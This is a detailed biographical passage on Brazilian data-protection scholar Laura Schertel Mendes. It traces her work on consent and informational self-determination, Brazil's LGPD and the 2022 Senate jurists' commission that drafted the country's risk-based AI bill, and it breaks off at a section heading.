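# Laura Schertel Mendes: data-protection scholar and rapporteur of Brazil's 2022 commission on AI law

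## Legal training, academic posts and early research

Laura Schertel Ferreira Mendes is a Brazilian lawyer and law professor who works on data protection, the law on what governments and companies may do with information about people. She co-wrote the draft that became Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD) in 2018, according to her profile at IDP, a private higher-education and research institute in Brasília where she teaches. In 2022 she was rapporteur of the commission of jurists that advised the Senate on artificial intelligence, and so prepared and presented its report and proposed text. That text became PL 2338/2023, Brazil's main AI bill. She brought to AI two questions that data protection lawyers had argued over for decades: what people can do about decisions computers make about them, and how much it helps to ask their permission first.

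### From Brasília to Berlin

Mendes earned her law degree at the University of Brasília (UnB) and stayed for a master's in Law, State and Constitution. Cristiano Paixão, who had guided her academic work since she was an undergraduate, supervised her dissertation, which she submitted in June 2008. During those years she also worked in the Ministry of Justice's consumer-protection department, and her choice of subject reflects that job. In *Transparência e privacidade* ("Transparency and Privacy"), Mendes (2008) studied what companies do with their customers' data and argued for a general data protection law, which Brazil did not yet have.

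Mendes hypothesised that data protection grows out of the right to privacy but covers more. In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis had described privacy as a defence against intrusion, with photographers and newspapers in mind. Mendes pointed to harms that this idea covers poorly, such as a health plan that uses patients' genetic data or a supermarket that discriminates by postcode. The supermarket harms people by treating them unequally, not by exposing a secret. Because it does this to many people at once, she wanted collective remedies as well as individual ones. She did not expect the market to help, because she thought it reinforced the consumer's weak position.

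Much of the dissertation draws on a 2006 book by the jurist Danilo Doneda about the move from privacy to data protection. The two soon worked together on the ministry's manual about consumers' personal data, Doneda (2010), which lists Mendes as a supervisor.

She then went to Germany for a doctorate in private law at Humboldt University of Berlin, on a scholarship from the DAAD, the German academic exchange service, according to her author note in Mendes and Fonseca (2020), *STF reconhece direito fundamental à proteção de dados*. She defended her thesis in 2014 and graduated summa cum laude. De Gruyter published it the following year as Schertel Mendes (2015), *Schutz vor Informationsrisiken und Gewährleistung einer gehaltvollen Zustimmung*, or "Protection against information risks and the guarantee of meaningful consent". The Brazilian publisher Saraiva published her book on privacy, data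 protection and consumer defence in 2014. Its subtitle refers to the "general lines of a new fundamental right", reflecting the dissertation's claim that data protection deserves its own constitutional standing.

### Informational self-determination

The right she had in mind has a German model. *Autodeterminação informativa* (Mendes, 2020), an article in Portuguese that draws on the first chapter of the thesis, traces that model's development through the decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court.

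Article 2(1) of the German constitution guarantees everyone the free development of their personality but does not mention data. In 1957 the Federal Constitutional Court read the article as a general freedom to act, in a case about the authorities' refusal to extend the passport of a politician named Elfes. That freedom does little for people who object to what others are finding out about them. In 1969 and 1970 the court therefore added a protected private sphere and began to sort information by how intimate it was. The state could ask households about their holiday trips in a sample census, because trips belong to the outside world, but it needed both spouses' consent to give a couple's divorce file to a disciplinary investigator.

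*Habeas data e autodeterminação informativa* (Mendes, 2018) describes two faults that German scholars found with this sorting. People differ widely in what they want to keep private, and the sensitivity of a fact depends on who uses it and for what. An address, for example, is harmless on an envelope but less so in a file of bad debtors.

A 1982 law required people to answer questions in the 1983 census about their occupation, home and place of work, and set a fine for those who refused. Officials could check the answers against public registers and pass data on to other agencies. Many citizens complained to the court, which upheld the census in general but struck down the rules on comparing and transferring the answers.

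The questions were fairly dull, but the judges worried that computers could store the answers without limit and combine them into a full profile of a person who had no part in making it and could not correct it. When data can be processed this way, no personal data are insignificant. The court reasoned that citizens who cannot tell who knows what about them no longer decide freely how to behave, which harms democracy as much as it harms them. It derived a right to informational self-determination from Article 2(1) together with the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1(1). This right gives each person the power to decide, in principle, on the disclosure and use of data about them.

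The court recognised the right only "in principle", holding that information about a person also depicts social reality, so nobody has absolute control over it. Parliament may limit the right to serve an overriding general interest, through a clear and proportionate law that includes organisational and procedural safeguards. For statistics, the court did not insist on a single fixed purpose, because no one can list in advance everything a statistic will be used for. It asked for safeguards such as anonymisation and secrecy instead.

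Germany already had a federal data protection law, state laws and dozens of supervisory authorities when its parliament passed the census act, and none of them prevented it. Mendes concluded that Brazil's LGPD needed a fundamental right behind it, because an ordinary law cannot protect citizens from later ordinary laws. Brazil's Supreme Court recognized such a right in 2020. She also valued how abstract the German right is. It covers any record that identifies a person, whatever the subject, so courts can apply it to new kinds of processing without first asking whether the data are intimate.

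### Why consent protects people poorly

In data protection, consent is the legal act by which people exercise a right to decide. Mendes wrote in her dissertation that consent is valid only if the person gives it freely, for a specific purpose, and knows what the data are for and what will follow from a refusal. Her example of the supermarket loyalty card shows how hard these conditions are to meet.

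A customer fills in a form for a discount card. The shop can then link her purchases to her address and learn how often she comes, on which days, whether she has children and which brands she likes. She receives offers that suit her better, but the shop can also score its customers by how recently and how often they came and how much they spent. Mendes warned that such scoring may lead a company to exclude people with less money. The customer, who signed up for the discount, may never notice that the card is a means of monitoring her.

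Even if a consent form explains everything, a shopper still has to guess what years of purchase records might reveal when combined with other data, and weigh that guess against a few reais off today's bill. Mendes and Fonseca (2020), in *Proteção de dados para além do consentimento*, put people's cognitive limits first among three shortcomings of consent.

The customer can also refuse the shop's terms, which she cannot negotiate, but then she pays full price every week. In *A Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (2019), which updates a chapter of the 2014 book, Mendes writes that people rarely use their right to refuse because they would lose goods, services or benefits. She quotes the legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, who asked whether it is acceptable that only hermits can exercise data protection.

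Customers who refuse the card are still sorted. The dissertation describes ACORN and MOSAIC, two programs that the companies CACI and Experian used to map people by where they live, based on census data. Everyone in an area gets the same label, whether or not they signed anything. Consent is hardest to apply here, because the firm needs no permission from the people it classifies.

People who do agree may be worse placed if something goes wrong, since the company can point to their permission. Doneda called this the paradox of privacy, because people have to authorise the processing before they can seek protection from it. In 2008 Mendes answered that lawyers should treat consent as a one-sided permission that a person can withdraw, rather than as the acceptance of a contract. She added that giving consent does not signal a lack of interest in legal protection. Her test for the loyalty card,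 though, was still whether the customer had agreed and knew the purpose. She had described the weakness of consent at length but had not yet proposed much to supplement it.

Mendes, largely following Mayer-Schönberger, describes the history of data-protection law as a series of attempts to fix the weaknesses of earlier laws. Statutes of the 1970s, such as those of the German state of Hesse and of Sweden, controlled databases through licences and registration and gave little attention to individual rights. The laws that followed relied on the individual's right to refuse. After the census ruling, lawmakers gave people a say at every stage from collection to transfer, but few people were in a position to use it. Legislators then removed some choices from individuals, for instance by banning or restricting the use of data on ethnicity, religion or political opinion. The most recent laws, including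 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, place more of the burden on the organisations that process data. These organisations must write impact reports and build privacy into their systems, on the reasoning that they can control the risks better than their customers can.

### The doctoral thesis

The census ruling was about the state. Private companies, such as supermarkets, have freedoms of their own and deal with customers mostly by contract. The thesis is about what informational self-determination can mean in those dealings.

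Under the German and European law of the time, a company could process personal data if the person consented or if one of several other statutory grounds applied, such as a balancing of interests. Mendes argued that this scheme relies too heavily on consent. People can give up most of their protection by consenting, yet the law does too little to check whether they had a real choice. The scheme also neglects the harm that can follow when someone later uses the data to make a decision about the person. She found both gaps in the German statute and in the EU's 1995 directive.

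She found support in newer decisions of the constitutional court. In a case about releases from professional confidentiality, the court had treated unequal bargaining power as a problem for informational self-determination. Mendes read such decisions as a reason to redefine the right itself. She proposed replacing a person's power to decide what happens to their data with protection that depends on how much danger the processing creates. The state would also have a duty to protect people from consent that only looks voluntary.

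Her model has two tiers. Broad legal grounds permit ordinary processing, provided that the data stay within their context and the person keeps some influence over them. Specific limits also apply where the danger is greater, and she examined two such situations. The first is online tracking, which threatens people's freedom to inform themselves and communicate. She wanted minimum standards for it, derived from the state's constitutional duty to protect. The second is decisions that companies base on personal information. She saw problems of opacity, error and discrimination in these decisions, expected big data to worsen them, and called for objective criteria for fair decision-making.

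Consent keeps a place in the model, but it has to be meaningful. Mendes examined several tools for this, including a ban on making a contract depend on consent to unrelated data use, judicial review of standard terms, and a clause in the draft EU regulation that made consent invalid where the parties were clearly unequal.

Under the model, the shop in the loyalty card example could keep the records it needs to run the discount with few formalities. If it also used them to decide which customers get worse terms, it would face stricter duties, whatever the customer had signed. This improves on the dissertation's approach because the protection no longer depends on the customer reading the form. But someone other than the customer must decide which uses are dangerous enough to require the stricter duties, and the customer may disagree. People drafting AI laws face the same problem when they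 list high-risk systems.

### Posts at UnB, IDP and Frankfurt

By 2018 Mendes was teaching in Brasília at IDP and at UnB, where she was *professora adjunta* of civil law, a career rank at Brazil's federal universities and not a part-time post. According to her 2018 author note, she was also a director of two associations: the DLJV, which brings together German and Portuguese-speaking lawyers, and Brasilcon, an institute for consumer policy and law. By late 2020 she was also directing IDP's Centre for Law, Internet and Society (CEDIS), according to the note to her article of that year. She coordinates IDP's professional master's in law, according to the institute's profile, which dates from 2020 or later.

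Two profiles from after the 2022 commission mention her stay in Frankfurt. Stanford HAI's *Laura Schertel Mendes*, a page at Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes her as a senior visiting researcher at Goethe University Frankfurt. Her fellowship there came from Capes, the Brazilian agency for graduate education, and Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Foundation. Internet Policy Review's *Laura Schertel Mendes* places her in the university's law department. Both pages still list her professorships at UnB and IDP, and Stanford's also lists her as director of CEDIS, co-director of the DLJV and a member of the national data protection council. Neither page is dated, so they show that she held these posts at some time after 2022, but not whether she held them in late 2026.

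CEDIS writes for practitioners and officials as much as for scholars. IDP lists a guide to applying the LGPD, with contributions from more than 20 experts in several countries, and a comparison of two disputes over digital platforms, Epic Games against Apple in the United States and Rappi against iFood in Brazil. Doneda, too, was a director of the centre, and after his death its members credited him and Mendes with bringing the group together. IDP's list of the centre's researchers includes people who also help make or apply the rules they study, among them a director of the national data protection authority (ANPD), advisers at the Supreme Court and a legislative consultant to the Chamber of Deputies. In a joint report with the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a privacy think tank, CEDIS pressed the government to set up the ANPD at once, because without it nobody would be guiding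 the public on how to apply the new law.

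## From the data protection bill to a constitutional right

The data protection law for which CEDIS wanted a regulator began as a trade issue. In 2004 Brazil's ministry of industry and foreign trade took up data protection, as Argentina pressed for common rules in Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. Over the next few years the subject moved to the consumer-protection department of the Ministry of Justice, where Mendes worked. *A proteção coletiva dos dados pessoais no Brasil* (Zanatta, 2023) gives a detailed account of that move and her part in it. Zanatta was close to the people he wrote about. He interviewed several of them, and Mendes sat on his doctoral panel and wrote an introduction to the book.

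### Writing the first draft

Mendes joined the department in June 2006 and became its coordinator of legal affairs in April 2007. In 2008 she represented it at a meeting of the Ibero-American data protection network in Cartagena, Colombia, where she met Danilo Doneda, whose book had informed her dissertation. Doneda had written much of his doctorate in Italy and, according to IDP, had worked at the Italian data protection authority with the jurist Stefano Rodotà. Back in Brazil, he advised the ministries that were looking into data protection.

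Zanatta, citing information from Doneda, dates the first sketch of a bill to the Cartagena meeting. The sketch built on technical advice to the science ministry about a possible Mercosur agreement. Mendes dates the first version a little later. At a hearing in August 2023, she told senators that she and Doneda had helped write it in 2009 (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2023). IDP's description of her as a co-author of the preliminary draft therefore refers to work she did as a ministry official with Doneda, who was then an outside consultant. He joined the department only in 2012, after she had left for her doctorate in Germany.

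A scandal in 2010 strengthened the department's case for a law. The American company Phorm sold internet providers a system that inspected customers' traffic, inferred their interests from the addresses of the pages they visited, and used the results to target advertising. The telecoms company Oi offered it in Brazil as a "Navigator" that was already active when customers first saw it. The department opened a case against Oi in June, and at a Senate hearing in October Mendes criticised the lack of transparency and informed consent. The competition authority, which looked only at effects on competition, had approved Phorm's contract with another provider. The department fined Oi 3.5 million reais under consumer law, but only in July 2014, more than a year after Oi said it had stopped using the system.

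On 30 November 2010 the Ministry of Justice opened the draft to public comment on a blog. Mendes attended the launch as a coordinator of the department, and Doneda as coordinator of the policy observatory that ran the consultation. Zanatta considers this more democratic than the earlier closed trade talks, but he concedes that few people took part and that a few organisations already active in the field dominated the discussion. The draft let groups defend data rights collectively, as Mendes had wanted in her dissertation, and Zanatta traces this to the department's background in consumer law.

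### Eight years to enactment

Her contribution is harder to trace after that. *Main innovations of the newest version of the Brazilian Draft Law* (Monteiro and Bioni, 2015) reports that the ministry published a second version in January 2015, received more than 1,500 comments and released a revised text on 20 October. Mendes had by then returned from Berlin and was coordinating CEDIS.

In August 2015 a Senate committee invited her to discuss a rival bill, PLS 330/2013, which senator Aloysio Nunes Ferreira had rewritten. According to the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2015), she praised his version for taking the form of a general law, because broad principles can outlast particular technologies. She also approved of a clause that would let companies process data without consent for their own legitimate interests. She called it innovative compared with other Brazilian proposals, which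 suggests that the ministry's draft still lacked such a clause.

She told the senators that a person's control over data still mattered but could no longer be the only basis for protection. Companies would also have to answer for how they handled data and build privacy into their products. Her argument resembled the one in her thesis, but here she put more weight on codes of conduct that companies write and public authorities approve.

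The ministry's text reached Congress in 2016 as PL 5276/2016. Mendes and Doneda (2016) analysed it in a law journal article, *A legal framework to the digital citizenship*. Business groups wanted the law to cover only data about identified or identifiable people whose individual privacy might suffer. Zanatta describes how academics, officials and campaigners won a broader definition of personal data, along with rights concerning profiles and automated analysis. The broader definition matters because a company can learn a lot about people from location records or browsing data without knowing their names.

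Congress passed the bill unanimously, and President Michel Temer signed it on 14 August 2018. The new law replaced sectoral laws that had protected individuals weakly and left companies unsure of their duties. *Privacidade e dados pessoais* (2019), published by the Brazilian internet research centre Cetic.br, calls these earlier laws a patchwork.

The new law had no regulator. The government had not agreed on one internally, so its bill did not include one. Congress added one, the ANPD, but Temer vetoed it, arguing that only the executive may propose such a body. In December 2018 he created the ANPD by provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress approves it. Nazareno and Pinheiro, in a study published by the Chamber of Deputies, describe creating the regulator as the measure's main aim.

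### Legal bases, rights and automated decisions

Under the LGPD an organisation needs a legal basis, a reason the law accepts, before it may process personal data. The law lists ten for ordinary data, including consent, carrying out a contract, obeying a legal duty, protecting credit and pursuing a legitimate interest, a basis Mendes had praised in 2015. A company that relies on its legitimate interest must weigh that interest against the person's rights.

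This list does not by itself answer her thesis's objection to relying on consent, since European law already had a similar list. Brazil borrowed openly from Europe. The Rio de Janeiro branch of the bar association notes that deputy Orlando Silva, the rapporteur in the Chamber, described the EU regulation as the bill's inspiration (OABRJ, 2020).

Whichever basis the organisation uses, people also have the right to ask whether it holds data about them, get a copy, correct mistakes and have it delete data it does not need. They can take their data to another provider and withdraw any consent they gave.

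Article 20 of the LGPD comes closest to the second half of her thesis, on decisions that companies base on personal information. Under the 2018 text, if a bank's software turned down a loan application, the applicant could have a person review the refusal and could ask for clear information about the criteria and procedure. The bank could withhold trade secrets, but the ANPD could then audit the software for discrimination. Together these protections amount to informational due process, which is the chance to understand an automated decision about oneself, contest it and have a human review it.

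The provisional measure that created the ANPD also deleted the words "by a natural person" from Article 20, removing human review before anyone could use it. Silva, again the rapporteur, points out in *Parecer sobre a Medida Provisória nº 869* that the measure changed the law's scope as well as setting up the authority. When Congress turned the measure into Law 13.853 in July 2019, it restored human review in a paragraph that let the ANPD adapt the duty to the size and type of organisation. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph, arguing that it would make many start-ups' business models unworkable and reduce the supply of credit. Congress let the veto stand.

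The loan applicant can therefore still demand a review, but the bank may have software do it. If an employee took a real part in the refusal, Article 20 does not apply, because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The members of the 2022 AI commission knew about both limits when they drafted a right to human participation.

### The IBGE ruling and the 2022 amendment

An important test of data protection came during the period the LGPD gave companies and public bodies to adapt. In April 2020, when the pandemic kept survey interviewers from visiting homes, a provisional measure required telephone companies to give the statistics agency IBGE their customers' names, numbers and addresses. The bar association and several political parties challenged it in the Supreme Court, with ADI 6387 as the lead case. Justice Rosa Weber suspended the measure, and the full court confirmed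 her decision on 7 May by ten votes to one.

The court held that the constitution protected even names and telephone numbers, which are hardly secret. It found that the measure did not define precisely what IBGE would do with the data, did not show that the agency needed so much of it, and gave people too little protection against leaks and misuse. The court did not object to official statistics as such. Estela Aranha, then a digital-rights adviser at the Ministry of Justice, told the 2023 Senado Federal hearing that the decision changed the court's earlier case law and recognised data protection as a separate right implicit in the constitution.

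The dispute resembled the German census case, except that Brazil's data protection statute was not yet in force, so the judges had to rely on the constitution. It is unclear how much the ruling owed to Mendes's writing. Aranha credited the bar association with a central role, Doneda with the oral argument and the lawyer Bruno Bioni with presenting the main concepts, but did not mention Mendes among them. The court's reasoning is close to the German doctrine Mendes had explained in Portuguese in 2018, but other Brazilian scholars, including Doneda, had worked on the same ideas, so the similarity alone does not show whom the judges followed. Mendes and Fonseca then wrote a commentary whose title stated that the court had recognised a fundamental right.

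In February 2022, Congress added the right to the constitution through Constitutional Amendment 115, which Senator Eduardo Gomes had proposed in 2019 as PEC 17. Aranha saw the amendment as making explicit a right that already existed. The explicit text is still useful, because judges could have narrowed an implied right by reinterpreting the constitution. The amendment also gave only the federal level the power to make data protection law. Waldemar Ortunho, president of the ANPD, told the same hearing that this kept states and municipalities from making conflicting rules and would help Brazil negotiate international data transfers.

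Courts have applied the LGPD more each year since it came into force in September 2020. Mendes coordinates an IDP project, run with the legal-information company Jusbrasil, that tracks these decisions. She told the senators that the project had found about 600 decisions applying the law directly in the first year and a little over 1,000 in the second, and that she expected between 5,000 and 6,000 in the third.

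### Data in criminal investigations

The LGPD does not cover public security or criminal investigation and calls for a separate law on them. In November 2019 the president of the Chamber of Deputies set up a commission of jurists to draft one. Nefi Cordeiro, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and Mendes was its rapporteur, the role she later held on the Senate's AI commission.

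The *Anteprojeto de Lei de Proteção de Dados para segurança pública* (2020) would have bound federal, state and municipal authorities. Like German constitutional law, it tied data protection to the free development of personality. It gave supervision to the National Council of Justice, which oversees Brazil's courts, instead of the ANPD. It also limited surveillance technology that identifies people continuously and in real time. Police could use it only in connection with an individual criminal case and with authorization from both a statute and a judge, so they could not have scanned every face in a station to look for a wanted person.

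Such limits would somewhat reduce investigators' speed and reach. But *O anteprojeto da LGPD Penal e as regras sobre transferência internacional* (2021) argues that without a law, they can lack proper guidance on how to handle data. The report also compares the draft with foreign systems, mainly the European one, because investigators exchange data across borders.

The commission delivered its text in November 2020, and Congress did not pass it. In August 2023 Aranha still listed criminal data protection among the laws Brazil needed and called the draft an excellent starting point. The AI commission had faced the same gap in 2022. It proposed that a federal law should first set the conditions for live facial recognition in public security, rather than settling the rules itself.

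### Doneda and the National Council

Doneda coordinated one of the AI commission's working groups but was too ill to attend its final meeting on 1 December 2022. The Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) show that Mendes addressed him directly before presenting the report. She thanked him for teaching them "to always put the human being first" and for building a community of technology lawyers in Brazil. She credited the country's international reputation in data protection to his work, contacts and generosity with his knowledge, and said he had transformed her life.

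Doneda died later that month, aged 52. Gomes had proposed a national data protection day on 14 August, the LGPD's anniversary. He moved it to Doneda's birthday, 17 July, and Brazil marked it for the first time in 2026, according to the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2026).

Doneda had also sat on the first National Data Protection and Privacy Council, representing one of the houses of Congress. The council advises the ANPD and has 23 members from several sectors. When the government set it up, the news outlet Brasil de Fato objected that Brazil's president would make the final choice of each sector's representatives.

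Mendes's Stanford profile mentions her seat on the council. She probably joined after August 2023, because at a hearing that month Ortunho greeted three other speakers as members of the first council and her as a professor. She was an ordinary member at least in 2024 and 2025, since CNPD's *Relatório de Atividades 2024-2025* (2025) names other people as president and vice-president. She may have left by August 2026, when Gomes, at the Senate's session for the new data protection day, introduced the lawyer Fabricio da Mota Alves as a council member and Mendes as a lawyer and a professor at UnB.

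## Rapporteur of the Senate's commission on AI, 2022

At the start of 2022, the Senate had several bills on artificial intelligence pending and was considering three of them together. Two came from senators. According to a later Senate report, Styvenson Valentim's PL 5.051/2019 set out principles for the use of AI, and Veneziano Vital do Rêgo's PL 872/2021 dealt with ethical guidelines. The third, PL 21/2020, mattered more because the Chamber of Deputies had already passed it.

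### The bill from the Chamber

Deputy Eduardo Bismarck presented PL 21/2020 in February 2020. The Chamber fast-tracked it in July 2021 and approved it that September. Belli, Gaspar and Curzi (2022) point out in *AI Regulation in Brazil* that the bill had ten articles, compared with 85 in the European Commission's proposed AI Act. According to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*, the bill made regulation the exception, left AI in each sector to that sector's regulator, and set no specific obligations or penalties for companies.

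The bill offered less than the LGPD already did on two points. The LGPD forbids processing personal data for unlawful or abusive discrimination, while the bill referred only to mitigating the possibility of such discrimination. The bill also provided for information about a system's general criteria only where there was potential for considerable risk to fundamental rights, a condition that Article 20 of the LGPD does not impose.

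Its most criticized rule would have required victims seeking compensation to prove that a developer or operator had acted intentionally or negligently. Belli and colleagues compare this to what Roman jurists called a *probatio diabolica*, an impossible proof. They reason that people who do not understand a system, or do not know that a company is using one, can hardly show which firm made the mistake. After experts objected at hearings, the Chamber exempted consumers and people harmed by public services from having to prove fault. A job applicant whom a program had wrongly screened out would probably still have had to prove it.

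Valentim's bill was stricter. It made every automated decision subordinate to a human one and held the human supervisor liable for any damage. Belli and colleagues thought this too burdensome for low-risk uses of AI.

### How the commission worked

The Senate did not vote on PL 21/2020. On 17 February 2022 its president, Rodrigo Pacheco, created a commission of jurists to draft a text that could replace all three bills. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and Mendes was the rapporteur. The other 16 members included Doneda, Bruno Bioni, Estela Aranha and Miriam Wimmer, who worked at the ANPD.

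The commission held its first meeting on 30 March. Ana Frazão, one of the members, expected her colleagues to agree on principles and disagree on how to achieve them, according to the Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). Mendes listed uses of AI that were already common, including credit scoring, the selection of job candidates and predictive policing, and warned that people could lose their liberty if a facial-recognition system misidentified them. She also cited the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein for the idea that developers can design AI to detect discrimination, which she called impossible with human decisions. That overstates the contrast. Although a program is easier to test repeatedly than a manager, researchers do find bias in human hiring, for example by sending employers matched applications under different names.

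The commission then held hearings on four days in April and May, with twelve panels and more than 20 hours of discussion. Mendes put the number of guests at about 60 when she spoke in May, and in December she referred to "more than 50" experts. They came from the banking federation, the National Confederation of Industry, Google, Meta, consumer groups, universities and organisations that study racism in algorithms.

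By 18 May, when she summed up what the commission had heard, Mendes had already settled on the main reason for going beyond PL 21/2020, according to the Senado Federal's *Ata da 6ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). She said that principles can guide judges well but do not always show companies and developers what to do. Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes, a researcher at the privacy organisation Data Privacy Brasil, had made a related point about all three bills, which mentioned risk but had no procedure for assessing it. Mendes reported that the speakers broadly agreed that the law needed concrete duties. They disagreed more about liability and about whether one central authority or the existing sector regulators should enforce the law.

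The commission then split into five groups:

- concepts and principles
- rights and governance
- risk categories and impact assessment
- innovation
- supervision

Doneda, Wimmer, Clara Iglesias Keller, Bioni and Mariana Valente coordinated them. In June the commission held a two-day international seminar, whose speakers included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and officials from the European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission. It also received 102 written submissions, according to the Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022). In July the Senate doubled the commission's original 120-day term, which had proved too short.

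As rapporteur, Mendes presented the work plan, summarised the hearings, took in members' comments and combined the groups' chapters into one text. Filipe Medon, another member, credited her with organising the debates and with the final wording. The members had equal votes, and she could not impose a clause on them.

The commission approved the report on 1 December in a meeting of less than an hour. Mendes presented it by video from Germany, with a cold and a bad connection. Nobody asked to speak when Cueva opened the discussion, and the vote was unanimous. Mendes then told her colleagues that the report "is not mine, it is a collective report", according to the Senado Federal transcript.

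Her description fits the way the groups wrote the chapters, but it also makes her own influence hard to measure. At the handover on 6 December, Cueva remarked that members had argued intensely in internal meetings and said very little in public ones. Thiago Sombra praised him and Mendes for finding compromises among very different people. Nobody explained who had conceded what, so the public transcripts do not show which clauses she had fought for or accepted reluctantly. The Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) records a final report of more than 900 pages, with a draft law of just over 40 articles.

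### Definitions and rights

The 2022 draft defines an AI system as a computer system with some degree of autonomy that infers how to reach a set of objectives, through machine learning or through logic and knowledge representation. The system uses data from people or machines to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions that can influence a real or virtual environment. The definition therefore covers older programs that reason from coded knowledge as well as those that learn from examples.

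The draft gives duties to suppliers and operators, which can be people or organisations. A supplier develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, to market it or use it in a service under its own name. An operator uses a system in its own name or for its own benefit, unless the use is personal and non-professional. Some foreign texts call the operator a "user", but Mendes explained that Brazilians would take that word to mean the final consumer.

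She presented the draft as resting on rights, risk categories and governance. It gives rights to anyone affected by an AI system, however low its risk. People have the right to know beforehand that they are dealing with AI and to ask for an explanation of its decision, recommendation or prediction. They can contest the outcome if it has legal effects or significantly affects their interests. They also have rights to human participation in decisions, to non-discrimination and the correction of discriminatory bias, and to privacy and data protection.

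The draft gives affected people rights they can enforce before authorities and courts. It goes further than Article 20 of the LGPD because it also covers partly automated decisions, as Bioni noted at the handover. It also restores a right to human involvement, which Bolsonaro's veto had kept out of the LGPD. But that right depends on the context and the state of technology, so companies have room to argue that human involvement is impractical.

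### Banned and high-risk uses

The draft combines these rights with risk-based regulation, in which the burden of the rules grows with the danger of the use. It bans three uses outright:

- subliminal techniques that lead people to behave in ways harmful to their health or safety
- systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a group, such as children or people with disabilities, to the same effect
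- universal scores by which public authorities rank people according to their social behaviour or personality

Mendes thought the ban on exploiting vulnerable groups changed little, because Brazil's Consumer Defence Code already prohibited many similar practices. The ban on social scoring applied only to public authorities, so it would not cover a company that scored people's general conduct, although the rest of the draft could still apply.

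The draft leaves police use of live facial recognition off the list, but allows real-time biometric identification in public security only if a federal law first authorises it and sets detailed requirements. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, drawing on an interview with Valente, reports that the commission discussed a complete ban and chose this moratorium instead. Until Congress passed such a law, the moratorium would have much the same practical effect as a ban. A ban would not have been much harder to undo, since Congress could repeal it by ordinary law. But by choosing a moratorium, the commission invited legislators to write the conditions for the practice instead of telling them it was unacceptable.

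High-risk systems may operate under stricter duties. The uses that Mendes read out, warning that she might not get through them all, included:

- critical infrastructure
- access to education and vocational training
- recruitment and the assessment of job candidates
- essential public and private services
- credit assessment
- the administration of justice
- autonomous vehicles that could endanger people
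- medical diagnosis and procedures
- biometric identification and criminal investigation
- migration and border control

The list is closed, so a system that is not on it is not high-risk. Mendes defended this on grounds of legal certainty, since a supplier can classify its product by looking it up. Because a closed list can miss new dangers, the draft lets the supervising authority update it without waiting for Congress to amend the law. Her thesis had left open who decides which uses are dangerous enough for stricter duties. The commission's answer was that legislators would write the first list and a regulator would revise it.

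### Duties, liability and supervision

A few duties, mainly on transparency, apply to every system. For high-risk systems, companies must also keep documentation and automatic logs, test reliability, manage data to prevent discriminatory bias, use an inclusive development team, and take technical steps to make results explainable. The commission's outline, the Senado Federal's *Estrutura base do Projeto de Lei*, also provides for an algorithmic impact assessment of these systems, a documented study of the harms a system may cause and the measures taken against them. The draft describes the steps of the assessment and treats it as a public document.

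Members debated whether the state's use of AI needed its own chapter, and settled on a single provision giving public bodies extra duties. Before using a high-risk system, a public body would have to consult the public. It would also have to record who had access to the system, use data from reliable sources, publish its assessments, and make it easy for citizens to get an explanation and a human review.

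Under the draft, a supplier or operator whose AI system causes harm must compensate for it in full, however autonomous the system was. The type of liability depends on the system's risk. For high-risk and banned systems, liability is strict, so the victim does not have to prove fault, and each company is liable for its share in the damage. For other systems, the company is presumed to be at fault and must show otherwise. Dora Kaufman, a professor at PUC-SP, had described the same division at the hearings, citing a proposal from the European Parliament.

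In consumer cases, the Consumer Defence Code continues to apply, with strict and joint liability. Mendes noted that PL 21/2020 had already preserved it. (The transcript has "PL 2120", apparently a slip for "PL 21/20".)

The commission wanted a central authority to receive the impact assessments, update the high-risk list and check that companies met their duties. It left the choice of authority to the executive. This avoided the objection on which Temer had vetoed the ANPD in 2018, but it meant that nobody could yet judge whether the regulator would have the staff or independence it needed. The authority would be able to impose penalties, approve industry codes of practice and authorise sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under supervision. Companies would also have to report serious incidents. To encourage research, the draft included a right to mine data. A professor at the hearings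 had called data mining essential to modern science and often barely legal in Brazil.

### A credit score under the draft

Suppose a software firm sells a bank a program that predicts whether loan applicants will repay. The firm is the supplier and the bank is the operator. The ban on social scoring does not cover the program, because the bank is not a public authority and the score concerns only credit. But credit assessment is on the high-risk list, so the firm must classify the program as high-risk before marketing it.

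The program may have learned from the bank's past loans. If the bank used to lend less in poor neighbourhoods, the program could learn to mark down people who live there. The firm and the bank must manage the data to prevent this. They must also test the program, log its operation and make its results explainable. The authority receives the impact assessment and can examine it.

A woman applies for a loan, and the bank tells her in advance that it uses AI. The program gives her a low score, and an employee considers it and turns her down. The employee's part in the refusal would defeat a claim under Article 20 of the LGPD. Under the draft, she can still ask for an explanation of the score, because the right extends to predictions and recommendations. The refusal significantly affects her interests, so she can contest it. She can also ask for a person to take part in the decision and, if her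 postcode explains the low score, for the bank to correct the bias. If the bank ignores her, she can go to the authority or to court.

She does not gain a right to the loan. The bank may review her application again and refuse her for a sound reason, such as debts she cannot repay.

If the refusal was wrongful and cost her money, under strict liability she would not have to prove negligence, but she would still have to show that the system caused her loss. But an individual borrower is normally a consumer, so she could claim the full amount from either company under the Consumer Defence Code, as she could have under PL 21/2020. For her, the draft's main advantages are therefore the duties that apply before the refusal and the explanation and review she can request afterwards. Its liability rules would make more difference to people outside consumer law, such as rejected job applicants.

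### Objections to the commission

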